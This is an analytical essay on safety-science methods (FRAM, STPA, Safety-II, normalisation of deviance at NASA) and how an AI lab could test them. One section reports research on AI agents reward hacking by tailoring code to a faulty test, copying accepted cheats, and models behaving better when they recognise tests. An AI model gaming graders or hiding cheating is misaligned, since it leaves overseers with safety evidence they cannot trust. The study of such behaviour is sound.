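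Verhagen and colleagues also find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by Safety-I measures, such as adverse events or adherence to protocols. They have a point about adherence, which can fall when a team drops a useless step. But the objection fails for adverse events, because for a fixed number of patients, more acceptable outcomes mean fewer unacceptable ones. A method that never reduced harm would therefore fail by Safety-II's own definition. The paper's most useful proposal is for researchers to spell out how an intervention is supposed to work, so that others can check each step even where the final outcome is too rare to measure.

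### A complaint about the whole field

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) say that all of safety science has stagnated. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged series of related theories rather than single theories. In his account, researchers protect a core of assumptions by adjusting auxiliary hypotheses when a prediction fails.

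Such adjustments can be legitimate. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed further planets and eventually found them. Similar attempts to explain Mercury's orbit failed, and general relativity later explained it. Lakatos held that a series of theories progresses if it keeps making new predictions and at least some come true, and degenerates if researchers spend their time explaining away failures.

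By this standard, an analyst may explain one bad evaluation by saying "the rerun must have combined with something else", provided she names the other factor and looks for it in later evaluations. If she says this after every surprise and never names the factor in advance, her theory is degenerating.

Rae and colleagues apply the standard in detail to three programmes: surveys of safety climate, safety cases, and STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. They say the same charges apply to Safety-II, resilience engineering, risk assessment and the behavioural safety that Cooper favours. Researchers have applied both STAMP and FRAM many times but have yet to find a case in which the two make different, testable predictions, so nobody has empirical grounds for preferring either.

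OpenAI has argued for structured safety documentation before large training runs continue, and many industries rely on safety cases to show that a system is safe. But Rae and colleagues find almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. A lab that rejected Safety-II for lack of evidence would therefore have trouble justifying some of the alternatives.

Their remedy has much in common with Safety-II. They want researchers to study work instead of accidents, to observe it directly, and to describe it before recommending changes. They also want research on safety methods to favour real cases over worked examples, and the FRAM model of a generic AI lab by Carlucci and colleagues is a worked example.

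### Forty drivers and a model of overtaking

*Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) compared one model's predictions with what people did. Grabbe and other colleagues had built the model to describe how a driver overtakes a car on a rural road. It has 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground. The researchers could not test them all, so they manipulated two and looked for effects on the overtaking driver.

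Forty drivers took part in a simulator experiment. Each driver followed a car travelling at 80 km/h and tried to overtake it on a 2.5 km straight, using gaps in the oncoming traffic. In some runs the car in front braked, accelerated and weaved erratically. In others the oncoming cars travelled at 120 km/h instead of 100, which shortened the gaps. Every driver completed nine runs, with one normal run and one run of each manipulation in each of three settings: in clear weather, behind a truck, and in fog and rain. Half of the drivers also had a countdown that pressed them to overtake early.

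The predictions came from the couplings. If the model linked the manipulated function directly to one of the driver's functions, such as judging the speed of the car in front, the output of that function should change. If the model showed no direct or indirect link, it should not. The researchers measured some outputs from driving data, such as speed and distance, and asked drivers to rate the timing and precision of others. They then sorted the predictions into the four categories of signal detection theory. These are the results for clear weather without the countdown:

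| | Erratic car in front | Faster oncoming cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (predicted a change, and one occurred) | 22 | 5 |
| False alarms (predicted a change, but none occurred) | 1 | 3 |
| Misses (predicted no change, but one occurred) | 5 | 4 |
| Correct rejections (predicted no change, and none occurred) | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy (share of predictions that were right) | 79% | 53% |

Grabbe and colleagues had set 70% as the passing threshold, so the model passed for the car in front and failed for the oncoming cars. They based that threshold partly on a review of how often people agree when they classify incidents. Such agreement doesn't measure how accurate a prediction is, so the threshold is poorly justified here.

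### A simpler rule would have scored higher

An accuracy of 79% needs a comparison. Predicting that every function would change, which requires no model, would have been more accurate than the model in both scenarios. With the erratic car, 27 of the 28 functions changed, so this rule would have scored 96%. With the faster oncoming cars, 9 of 15 changed, so it would have scored 60%. This check uses the published counts but is not part of the paper.

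The Matthews correlation coefficient guards against this problem by using all four counts. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than chance, and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. With H for hits, F for false alarms, M for misses and C for correct rejections, the formula is:

(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

For the erratic car, this gives −5 / √(23 × 27 × 1 × 5), or about −0.09. For the oncoming cars, it gives 3 / √(8 × 9 × 6 × 7), or about 0.05. Both are close to zero, so the model's predictions would have helped an observer very little in working out which functions would change. With faster oncoming cars, 5 of the 8 functions that the model predicted would change did so (63%), as did 4 of the 7 that it predicted would stay the same (57%).

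The paper reports 12 combinations of manipulation, road conditions and countdown, and the rule that predicts every function will change beats the model in 11 of them. The same drivers appear in several combinations, so these are not 12 independent tests. The rule also had an advantage because it was easy to pick after seeing how many functions had changed.

Grabbe and colleagues knew that other researchers recommend the Matthews coefficient. One of their two reasons for preferring accuracy was that a broad, complex model has difficulty scoring well, so a harsh measure would count against it. They wrote that accuracy seemed more appropriate "to obtain a high validity score". This is a poor reason, because a measure should not be more lenient when a model is broader and more complex.

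Their other reason is better. They tested only some of the functions that should not have changed, because the full model contains far too many. This left few possible correct rejections, and a coefficient that depends on so small a number is unstable. But accuracy is also most misleading when nearly all the cases are of one kind. The researchers recognised this risk and also reported the rates of hits and correct rejections.

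### What the test leaves open

The researchers may have detected changes too easily. For each function, they took the absolute difference between each driver's normal and manipulated runs, then checked whether the average difference was larger than a margin based on the 95% confidence interval for normal runs. Nobody drives exactly the same way twice, so the average would be above zero even if the manipulation did nothing.

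If Grabbe and colleagues used the usual confidence interval for a mean, the margin for 20 drivers would be about 0.47 standard deviations. Two unrelated measurements from a normal distribution differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. Two runs by the same driver usually differ by less, but ordinary variation between runs could still have been mistaken for an effect. Some of both the model's hits and its misses may therefore be spurious. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the normal runs to measure their variation would have been better.

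The countdown also seems to have failed to make drivers feel rushed. Those who had it reported slightly less time pressure than those who did not, so the study provides little evidence about how well the model works for hurried people.

Even a flawless experiment on this model could not have settled whether FRAM works. The team manipulated 2 of 210 foreground functions, in a simulator, for one kind of manoeuvre, so a good result would have been as hard to generalise as a poor one. Poor predictions could also come from either the method or the people who applied it, and the researchers say they cannot tell which.

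The experiment also did not test functional resonance, FRAM's central idea, because the researchers deliberately changed one function at a time. A coupling that appears to do nothing alone might matter when two or three others are also under strain. The researchers considered testing combinations but judged it impractical for a model of this size. A lab could test them in a model of six functions, which has only 15 pairs.

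Grabbe and colleagues conclude that tests like theirs can calibrate a FRAM model but not validate it. Analysts can test predictions about a few important couplings and correct the model where they fail. They would still need new data to find out whether the corrected model predicts any better, because anyone can adjust a model to fit known results. The researchers advise against using the approach for final decisions on whether to approve a safety-critical design, and a lab should apply the same limit to release decisions.

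### Whether two analysts would draw the same model

A method is reliable if different analysts reach the same result from the same material, or if one analyst does so on two occasions. Grabbe and colleagues accept that a method cannot be valid without being reliable. Yet they decided against the standard test, in which people repeat the analysis, because two analysts would probably not produce matching FRAM models and even one analyst might not produce the same model twice. The likelihood of a bad result makes the test more important. They suggest trying the test on small models first.

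Healthcare research does little to fill the gap. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues reviewed 68 papers that each presented a FRAM diagram in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (2026). Every paper set a scope and described functions, but only 45 covered potential variability and 30 covered how it combines. Only 20 covered all four main steps, from describing functions to managing their variability, even though reporting a single aspect of a step counted as covering it.

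Analysts also used the method's central term, "variability", in different ways. Some meant variation in a function that affects other functions, which fits Hollnagel's account. Others described variation inside a function without mentioning its effects, or meant only that people act differently. In 18 papers, at least two researchers analysed the data independently. One paper mentioned assessing inter-coder reliability, which measures how far such analysts agree.

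Several of the papers concluded that time pressure or timing mattered, even though their diagrams did not use the time aspect. The analysts must have learned this from interviews, observations or some other part of the study. A useful finding in a FRAM study may therefore have come from talking to the staff rather than from the model.

A lab can measure reliability with little effort by giving two analysts the same logs, interview notes and agreed list of 12 functions, and asking each to mark which functions affect which others. There are 12 × 11 = 132 possible links. Suppose each analyst marks 20 and they have 10 in common. They agree on those 10 and on the 102 that neither marked, or 112 of 132 (85%). But half of each analyst's links are missing from the other's model. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lab should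 report kappa and the number of shared links, and find out why the analysts disagreed before relying on either model.

### The reply that FRAM is for understanding

Defenders of FRAM can answer that it is meant to help people understand their work. Verhagen and colleagues write that it is not intended to "diagnose and fix" a system, though it may help people see where to intervene. Luijcks and colleagues think that its early steps are probably enough for a study that only aims to understand a process. Grabbe and colleagues similarly distinguish analytic methods, which help people understand something, from evaluative ones, which measure or predict it. An analytic method may not need to predict anything.

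This is a reasonable defence of many hospital studies. If a team maps a process and discovers that two departments have different ideas about who phones the patient, it has learned something, whether or not the diagram could predict next month's errors.

A lab that defends FRAM as a source of understanding rather than prediction can no longer cite a FRAM model as evidence that a safeguard will hold, that one risk is greater than another, or that a remedy will work. It would also have to give up most uses of the simulated variability scores, because ranking couplings means claiming that some matter more than others. Hollnagel's own method ends with analysts managing variability, and they cannot choose what to dampen without some expectation of what will happen. If analysts credit the method with foresight when a prediction succeeds but say it offers only understanding when one fails, they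 make it unfalsifiable in practice.

The defence also doesn't remove the need to check, because understanding can be mistaken and a diagram contains factual claims about the work. If it shows the monitor's risk score reaching the reviewer before she decides, analysts can use the logs to test that claim and may find it false. For part of their case, Grabbe and colleagues rely on weaker support. They assume that FRAM is theoretically sound because it is based on systems theory and users find it credible, but users can find a method credible even if it is wrong.

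### Turning a vague finding into a prediction

Carlucci and colleagues suggested that routine variability could weaken the independence of a lab's safeguards without any single control failing. Because they claimed only that this "could" happen, no result would prove them wrong. If the safeguards turn out to be independent, the weakening may not have happened yet.

To turn the finding into a prediction, a lab has to name the safeguards, the pressure on them, the measure and the result that would count as failure. In an invented example, it plants 400 known faults in proposed code changes over six months. It assigns half of them at random to weeks with a release deadline and half to quiet weeks, and it removes every planted fault before the code goes into use. A code reviewer and an analyst who reads the monitor's alerts check each change separately. Before starting, the lab writes down this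 prediction:

*At least a third more faults will get past both checks than the separate miss rates imply, and the shared deadline will explain most of the excess.*

Suppose that, out of 400 faults, the reviewer misses 120 and the analyst misses 80. If the checks were independent, about 400 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 24 faults would get past both. The prediction holds only if at least 32 do, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

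The number could also be high because some faults may be hard for anyone to find. The lab can distinguish the two explanations by calculating the expected number separately for deadline weeks and quiet weeks, then adding the results. If the shared deadline is responsible, most of the excess will disappear, because this calculation already allows for both checks being worse in deadline weeks.

| Result | Conclusion |
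|---|---|
| Fewer than 32 faults get past both checks | The prediction failed |
| 32 or more do, and most of the excess disappears in the separate calculation | The prediction held, and staggering the two teams' deadlines should help |
| 32 or more do, and most of the excess remains | The prediction failed, because the deadline does not explain the overlap |

Even if the prediction held, it would not show that FRAM is better than older methods, because a reliability engineer looking for common causes of failure would have predicted the same thing. To support FRAM in particular, the lab would need to find a case where the two methods predict different results and record both predictions before collecting the data.

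## When past success is a poor guide to safety

A lab can plant 400 faults in its own code and count how many its checks miss. It cannot run the same kind of test with disasters, so if it has never had one, its only evidence of safety is its clean record, which proves less than people tend to assume.

### Thirty releases without a disaster

Suppose a lab has made 30 releases and none of them led to a disaster. If every release carried the same chance of disaster, p, and the releases were independent, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

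p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

By the usual standard of evidence, the record rules out a risk of one disaster in five releases, but not a risk of one in eleven. The true risk may be far lower, but the lab would need other evidence to show that.

The lab can approximate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of releases, which gives 3/30, or 10%. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is accurate enough for 30 or more releases. By the same rule, a lab would need about 3,000 clean releases to lower the bound to 0.1%.

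Even the 9.5% bound is too low for a frontier lab, because its models change. If only the last five releases resemble the next one, the bound rises to 45%. If the new model can do something that no earlier model could, the record may be no evidence about that risk. Harm can also go unnoticed, since someone who stole a model's weights might wait a year before using them. If the lab would have noticed only half of all disasters, the 9.5% applies to that half, and the bound for all disasters is 19%.

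NASA had a record of about this length, 24 shuttle launches without such a loss, when it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one launch at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 launches without a loss had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer either estimate. Yet Feynman found that people in launch reviews often argued that a risk was acceptable because the shuttle had flown with it before.

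### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to stop hot gas escaping. The gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. Before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Company managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

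The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected the records to show managers breaking the rules, but found that they had followed them. In *System Effects*, she attributes the disaster partly to the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from expected performance until it seems normal.

After each flight, engineers examined the damage, decided what had caused it and tried to fix it. If the shuttle came back from the next flight with less damage, they concluded that the fix had worked. If the damage was worse than they had come to accept, they blamed circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that they took it to mean the shuttle was performing as predicted.

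NASA halted flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it lacked the time and money to thoroughly analyse an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The formal review before each launch was open to all and deliberately adversarial, but the reviewers relied on the project engineers for data. Each time the engineers judged the damage acceptable, the reviewers approved that judgement, and their approval helped justify the next flight.

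The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for a lab because it doesn't require anyone to be careless. NASA's staff felt safer because they had followed every procedure.

NASA reorganised after the accident, but its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to another familiar problem: insulating foam had broken off during launch. "We were comfortable with it," the programme manager said of the foam a few days later.

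A lab could drift in the same way under a rule that looks cautious. Suppose evaluators may spend up to a quarter less time on elicitation than they did for the previous release. If they cut the full quarter every time, four days shrink to less than one after five releases. A release record that compares each evaluation with "the usual" would not show this, because the usual figure falls too. The lab should also compare each release with a fixed standard.

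### Telling adaptation from drift

Advocates of Safety-II can reply that this is a reason to study normal work. Drift happens while nothing is going wrong, so a lab that waits for incidents will find it too late. Someone who regularly examines how evaluators adjust their work could notice the shrinking elicitation by the second or third release.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but everyone at NASA already knew about the damaged seals. What they got wrong was how dangerous the damage was. A Safety-II study in 1985 might have recorded the repeated repairs as a good example of engineers adapting to an imperfect design. A lab therefore needs some way to judge the adjustments it finds:

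| Question | Points to useful adaptation | Points to drift |
|---|---|---|
| How does the adjustment change over time? | It comes and goes with the conditions | It moves in one direction |
| What do staff compare it with? | The original standard | The last case they accepted |
| Why do they think it is safe? | Someone has tested it under difficult conditions | Nothing has gone wrong so far |
| What happens to the safety margin? | Someone measures it, and it holds | It shrinks, or nobody measures it |
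| What would make them stop? | A limit they set in advance | An accident |

These are rules of thumb, and an adjustment can show signs of each. At NASA, the third question would have been the most revealing. The Commission found that neither the agency nor its contractor understood why the damage kept happening, so a safe return showed only that the seals had held that time.

The same questions apply to an evaluator who reruns crashed tasks with a longer time limit. Her adjustment is probably useful if she makes it only when machines fail and someone has checked that the longer limit does not change the scores of tasks that ran normally. If the limit gets longer with every release, the lab should suspect drift.

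### Leveson's case for constraints

Nancy Leveson thinks that a search for useful adaptations is the wrong place to start. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Hollnagel has misdescribed her profession. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything, and that safety engineers have always put prevention ahead of reacting to accidents. In *Safety-III*, a 2026 paper on healthcare, she adds that hospitals do not wait for infections before sterilising equipment.

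This history is evidence against the strong claim that safety management needs a new paradigm. It is weaker evidence against the modest claim, because a lab can benefit from studying normal work even if nobody ever practised Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it.

Her objection to the definition of Safety-II is harder to answer. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and leak toxic waste on the same day, so increasing what goes right need not reduce what goes wrong. Similarly, a model can please millions of users while helping an attacker. Safety engineers avoid this problem by naming the losses they want to prevent. If a lab judges its release decisions by whether the evidence arrived in time and whether leaders answered objections, it has a clearer definition than "goes right", but it still has to say which harms the evidence should cover.

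Leveson also argues that success breeds overconfidence. If her husband always fills the car's tank, she may stop checking the fuel gauge and be stranded the first time he forgets. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. Leveson draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people looking for efficiency move towards the boundary of safe behaviour. They can usually find that boundary only by crossing it, and if nothing happens when they do, they conclude that the unsafe behaviour is fine.

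Leveson goes too far when she says that accident investigators need not study how things usually go right because the designers already know. Designers know how brakes work, but work also includes practices that nobody designed, such as the evaluator's rerun. In one of Leveson's own cases, a nurse did not give a patient a medicine needed before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm, but this operation was new to the hospital and nobody had told her that it required the medicine. Investigators could not have understood her decision without knowing what she normally did.

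Leveson accepts that people can learn from carefully designed experiments as well as from failures. A lab learns more from a test that an unsafe model would probably fail than from a month without incidents in which nothing tested the safeguards.

Leveson's alternative is to design constraints into the system and enforce them. Hollnagel objects that constraining variability also prevents good outcomes. Leveson replies that this is sometimes justified, as with locked cockpit doors. A Germanwings copilot once used the lock to keep the captain out and then deliberately crashed the plane, but she considers such cases much less likely than an attack from the cabin. Crews now have override codes, so the doors stay locked but the design allows a controlled exception.

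She also wants people to be able to adapt, but they can do so only if the system is designed to allow it. They need to learn that something is wrong in time to act, and they need a way to intervene. Operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed. OpenAI's staff were able to act on a Sunday night to limit the damage from the GPT-4o update because they could quickly change the model's instructions.

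Leveson credits this approach with aviation's low accident rates, but neither paper separates its effect from the effects of better engines, better training or the observation of ordinary flights. Some of the criticism of the evidence for Safety-II therefore also applies to the evidence for her method.

### STPA on a release decision

STPA is Leveson's method for working out which constraints a system needs. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The following invented example applies them to releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws.

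Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, in this case damage to other people's computer systems. They then name the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that users have access to hacking abilities that the safeguards cannot contain. The corresponding constraint is that users must not have such access. The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the analysis is meant to specify what "unsafe" means.

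In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure. The release group is a controller that can approve, restrict or withdraw the model. These control actions go to the deployment team, which runs the model, and evaluation reports and monitoring alerts come back as feedback. The group also has a process model, which is its beliefs about the system, and these can be wrong. An arrow from the group to the deployment team does not mean the team will carry out every order.

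Next, the analysts go through each control action and ask when it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The group does not restrict a model that has passed the threshold for hacking ability |
| The controller takes the action | The group approves a version that is more capable than the one evaluators tested |
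| The timing or order is wrong | The group withdraws the model days after attackers have started to use it |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The group limits access to trusted testers but lifts the limit before they finish |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because approving a release is dangerous only under some conditions.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The group might approve the wrong version because the evaluation report had no version number, so everyone assumed that it covered the final one. The analysts also consider sound decisions that are carried out incorrectly, such as when the group approves version 12 but the deployment system serves version 13. To prevent both scenarios, the deployment system must block any version without a matching evaluation report, which software can do even when everyone is busy.

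STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action regardless of how likely it is, even if a safeguard should stop it. Thirty releases without an incident would therefore not remove any row from the table of unsafe actions. The drawback is that the method does not show which scenarios deserve attention first, although analysts can rank them by the losses they might cause. The handbook describes its four types of unsafe action as provably complete, but analysts can still overlook some of the circumstances that make an action unsafe.

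*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to the development and operation of AI systems. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs included managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers concluded that STPA and failure mode analysis could usefully structure that work, but that the industry's pace would make either method hard to adopt. The interviews recorded first reactions, so they provide no evidence about whether STPA prevents harm.

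### The resilience engineers' answer

Resilience engineers answer that no design covers every situation. Suppose the lab enforces the rule about matching reports, and someone then finds a serious flaw in the version in use. The lab can fix it within an hour, but fully evaluating the fixed version takes a week. The designers could add an exception for urgent repairs, but they cannot foresee every such conflict, and staff will have to handle the ones they miss.

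Leveson considers it dangerous to depend on people adapting, and resilience engineers consider it unavoidable. Both can be right, but they disagree more fundamentally about how much of a complex system's behaviour designers can predict. The resilience engineers have a stronger case at a frontier lab than in an aircraft factory, because new models can surprise the people who built them. But some of the harms labs worry about would be irreversible, and for those a firm limit is safer than relying on somebody's judgement at the time.

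Carlucci and colleagues treat STPA and FRAM as complementary. Where a lab should start depends largely on what it is trying to find out:

| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is designing a new approval process | STPA | There is no ordinary work to observe yet |
| One mistake could do irreversible harm | STPA | Staff cannot afford to find the boundary by crossing it |
| Staff keep asking for exceptions to a rule | A study of normal work, with FRAM if several teams are involved | The rule may not fit the work |
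| The lab does something often and can check the results | A study of normal work | There are enough cases to compare |
| An AI agent may work against its controls | STPA and security testing | STPA does not assume obedience, whereas FRAM assumes good faith |

### When AI systems learn what passes

A lab can study success only if it can tell when a system has succeeded. This is difficult with AI systems because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model may learn to game the grading, or to behave better when it recognises a test. If it does either, its passing results are not independent evidence that it is safe.

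Suppose a model passes 30 safety tests, but it recognised 24 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other six are informative, so the zero-failure upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 9.5% to 39%. If it recognised all 30, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use. A lab seldom knows how many tests a model recognised, so it usually cannot correct the bound. Gaming can be just as misleading, as in the training run where Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning and the signs of cheating became hidden.

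The problem can get worse when agents see what has worked for other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six frontier models, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

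In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labelled each one accepted or rejected, and it accepted anything that passed the visible tests, including cheats. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
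| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Cheating also started without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

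The habit of cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared (39% against 32%). Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in those networks.

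To someone studying normal work, an accepted cheat could easily look like a useful adaptation. The agents could not satisfy the written procedure, so one of them found a way to get its work through, and the others adopted it. As at NASA, past acceptance became the reason for accepting more, but the agents changed within a few rounds instead of years, and they were breaking an explicit rule. Because they copied one another, 16 accepted submissions from one team would be much weaker evidence than 16 from agents working separately.

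The rates will not transfer directly to a lab, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

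Warnings from honest agents helped most before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when it had been accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept a submission only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. A lab that shares examples of good work among its agents should have someone check each example before the agents see it. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested that.

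## How a lab could test whether the method helps

A lab that reruns some of its evaluations to check the scores can use the same reruns to test whether FRAM helps. It could assign some evaluation teams to use FRAM and others to use a simpler method, then compare how many of each group's reports turn out to be wrong. The hospital and airline studies mostly lacked such a comparison, and the Dutch stepped-wedge trial never ran as planned.

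### Choosing an outcome and writing predictions

The test needs an outcome that occurs often enough to count, such as the share of evaluation reports that need material correction. A correction is material if it moves a score across a threshold or changes which safeguards the model needs. Scores vary a little from run to run, so the lab should decide beforehand how large a difference to treat as an error.

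Next, the lab writes down how much improvement it is looking for. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) advises planning a study around the smallest difference that would matter in practice. It also warns that published effects tend to be too large, because journals favour significant results and small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect. In the example below, the lab decides that FRAM is worth adopting if it cuts the share of faulty reports from 20% to 12%.

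The lab should also predict how the method will reduce errors. For instance, it might predict that evaluators who have mapped their work will ask to postpone the release meeting when a checkpoint arrives late, instead of cutting elicitation. If errors fall but evaluators cut elicitation as often as before, that explanation was wrong, and the lab has less reason to expect the improvement to last.

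### A rival with the same hours

Almost any method that gets colleagues to discuss their work might help a little, so the lab should compare FRAM with ordinary debriefing, the obvious alternative, as well as with doing nothing. In the version of debriefing that the US health agency AHRQ describes in *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, teams review key events, discuss what worked and what did not, and agree on changes.

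Debriefing also has more evidence behind it than FRAM. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. The review *Debriefs* cites an earlier meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli for the claim that good debriefings can make teams 25% more effective. Neither figure is about errors in AI evaluations.

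Both groups should spend the same amount of staff time. In the Dutch protocol, van Dijk and colleagues planned eight half-hour interviews per ward, which would take eight hours, counting both the interviewer's time and the staff's. If a lab adds a one-hour meeting for eight staff and the analyst, and 37 hours for the analyst to build the models, FRAM takes 54 hours per team. A team of eight could use those 54 hours to hold a 15-minute debriefing after each of 27 reports.

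Comparing the method with a strong alternative makes any difference harder to find. Naqvi and colleagues report that in the education of health professionals, comparisons with no teaching typically find effects of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but comparisons between two active methods often find only 0.1 to 0.3. A fall from 20% to 12% is about 0.22 standard deviations, so it is plausible but far from certain.

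If FRAM and debriefing do equally well, the trial cannot show whether both helped or neither did. The lab could find out by adding a third group of teams that carry on as before, but it would then need 50% more teams.

### Assigning teams while the models change

In a parallel trial, half the teams use FRAM and half use debriefing throughout. In a stepped-wedge trial, all teams start with debriefing and switch to FRAM at staggered times, in random order. A lab whose models and tools change every few months should normally choose the parallel design.

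A stepped-wedge trial collects most of its debriefing results early and most of its FRAM results late. Hemming and Taljaard (2020) point out in *Reflection on modern methods* that this design makes time a confounder, because anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the method.

Suppose FRAM has no effect at all. Four groups of teams switch to it one after another over five two-month periods, so that nobody uses it in the first period and everybody does in the last. At the start of the fourth period, a better grading tool cuts errors from 20% to 12% for everyone. If all groups write equally many reports, these are the average error rates:

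| | With debriefing | With FRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped-wedge trial | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| Parallel trial | 16.8% | 16.8% |

The stepped-wedge trial appears to show that FRAM prevented a quarter of the errors, but other changes over time could explain some of that reduction. Statisticians can correct for such changes by comparing only teams that worked in the same period, which preserves the benefit of randomisation, according to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*. However, many of the usual models assume that changes over time affect all teams alike, which is unlikely if one team gets a new tool months before another.

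The stepped-wedge design still has uses. It can need fewer teams, because it also compares each team with itself, and it may persuade managers who would take part only if their own team got the new method. For a lab whose only difficulty is training more than a few teams at a time, Hemming and Taljaard suggest running a parallel trial in batches. Each quarter, for example, the lab could enrol eight teams and assign four to each method, so that both groups face the same models.

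The lab should assign methods to teams at random, because managers might otherwise give FRAM to their most willing teams. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues recommend matching or stratifying when there are few groups to assign (*How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, 2015). A lab could pair teams that run similar evaluations and have similar error rates, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair uses FRAM. It should also avoid moving staff between the two groups during the trial, since they would take what they had learned with them.

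### How many reports the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of reports in each arm, meaning each of the two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 326

The 1.96 stands for two-sided significance at 5%, so the lab accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 stands for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 20% to only 16% takes about 1,440 reports per arm.

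This calculation treats every report as independent. Reports from one team resemble each other because the same people write them with the same habits, so each additional report from that team adds less information. The intra-team correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With 27 reports per team, about one a week for six months, and a correlation of 0.05, the lab has to multiply the number of reports by the design effect:

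1 + (27 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.3

Each arm then needs about 750 reports from 28 teams, or 56 teams in the whole trial. Few labs are likely to have that many evaluation teams, and writing more reports per team only partly makes up for having fewer teams. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check of whether there are enough teams. The number of teams per arm must exceed the number of reports each arm would need if reports were independent, multiplied by the correlation between reports from the same team, which here is 326 × 0.05 = 16.3.

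| Teams per arm | Reports needed from each team | Reports in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 27 | 1,512 |
| 20 | 84 | 3,360 |
| 17 | 443 | 15,062 |
| 16 | No number is enough | |

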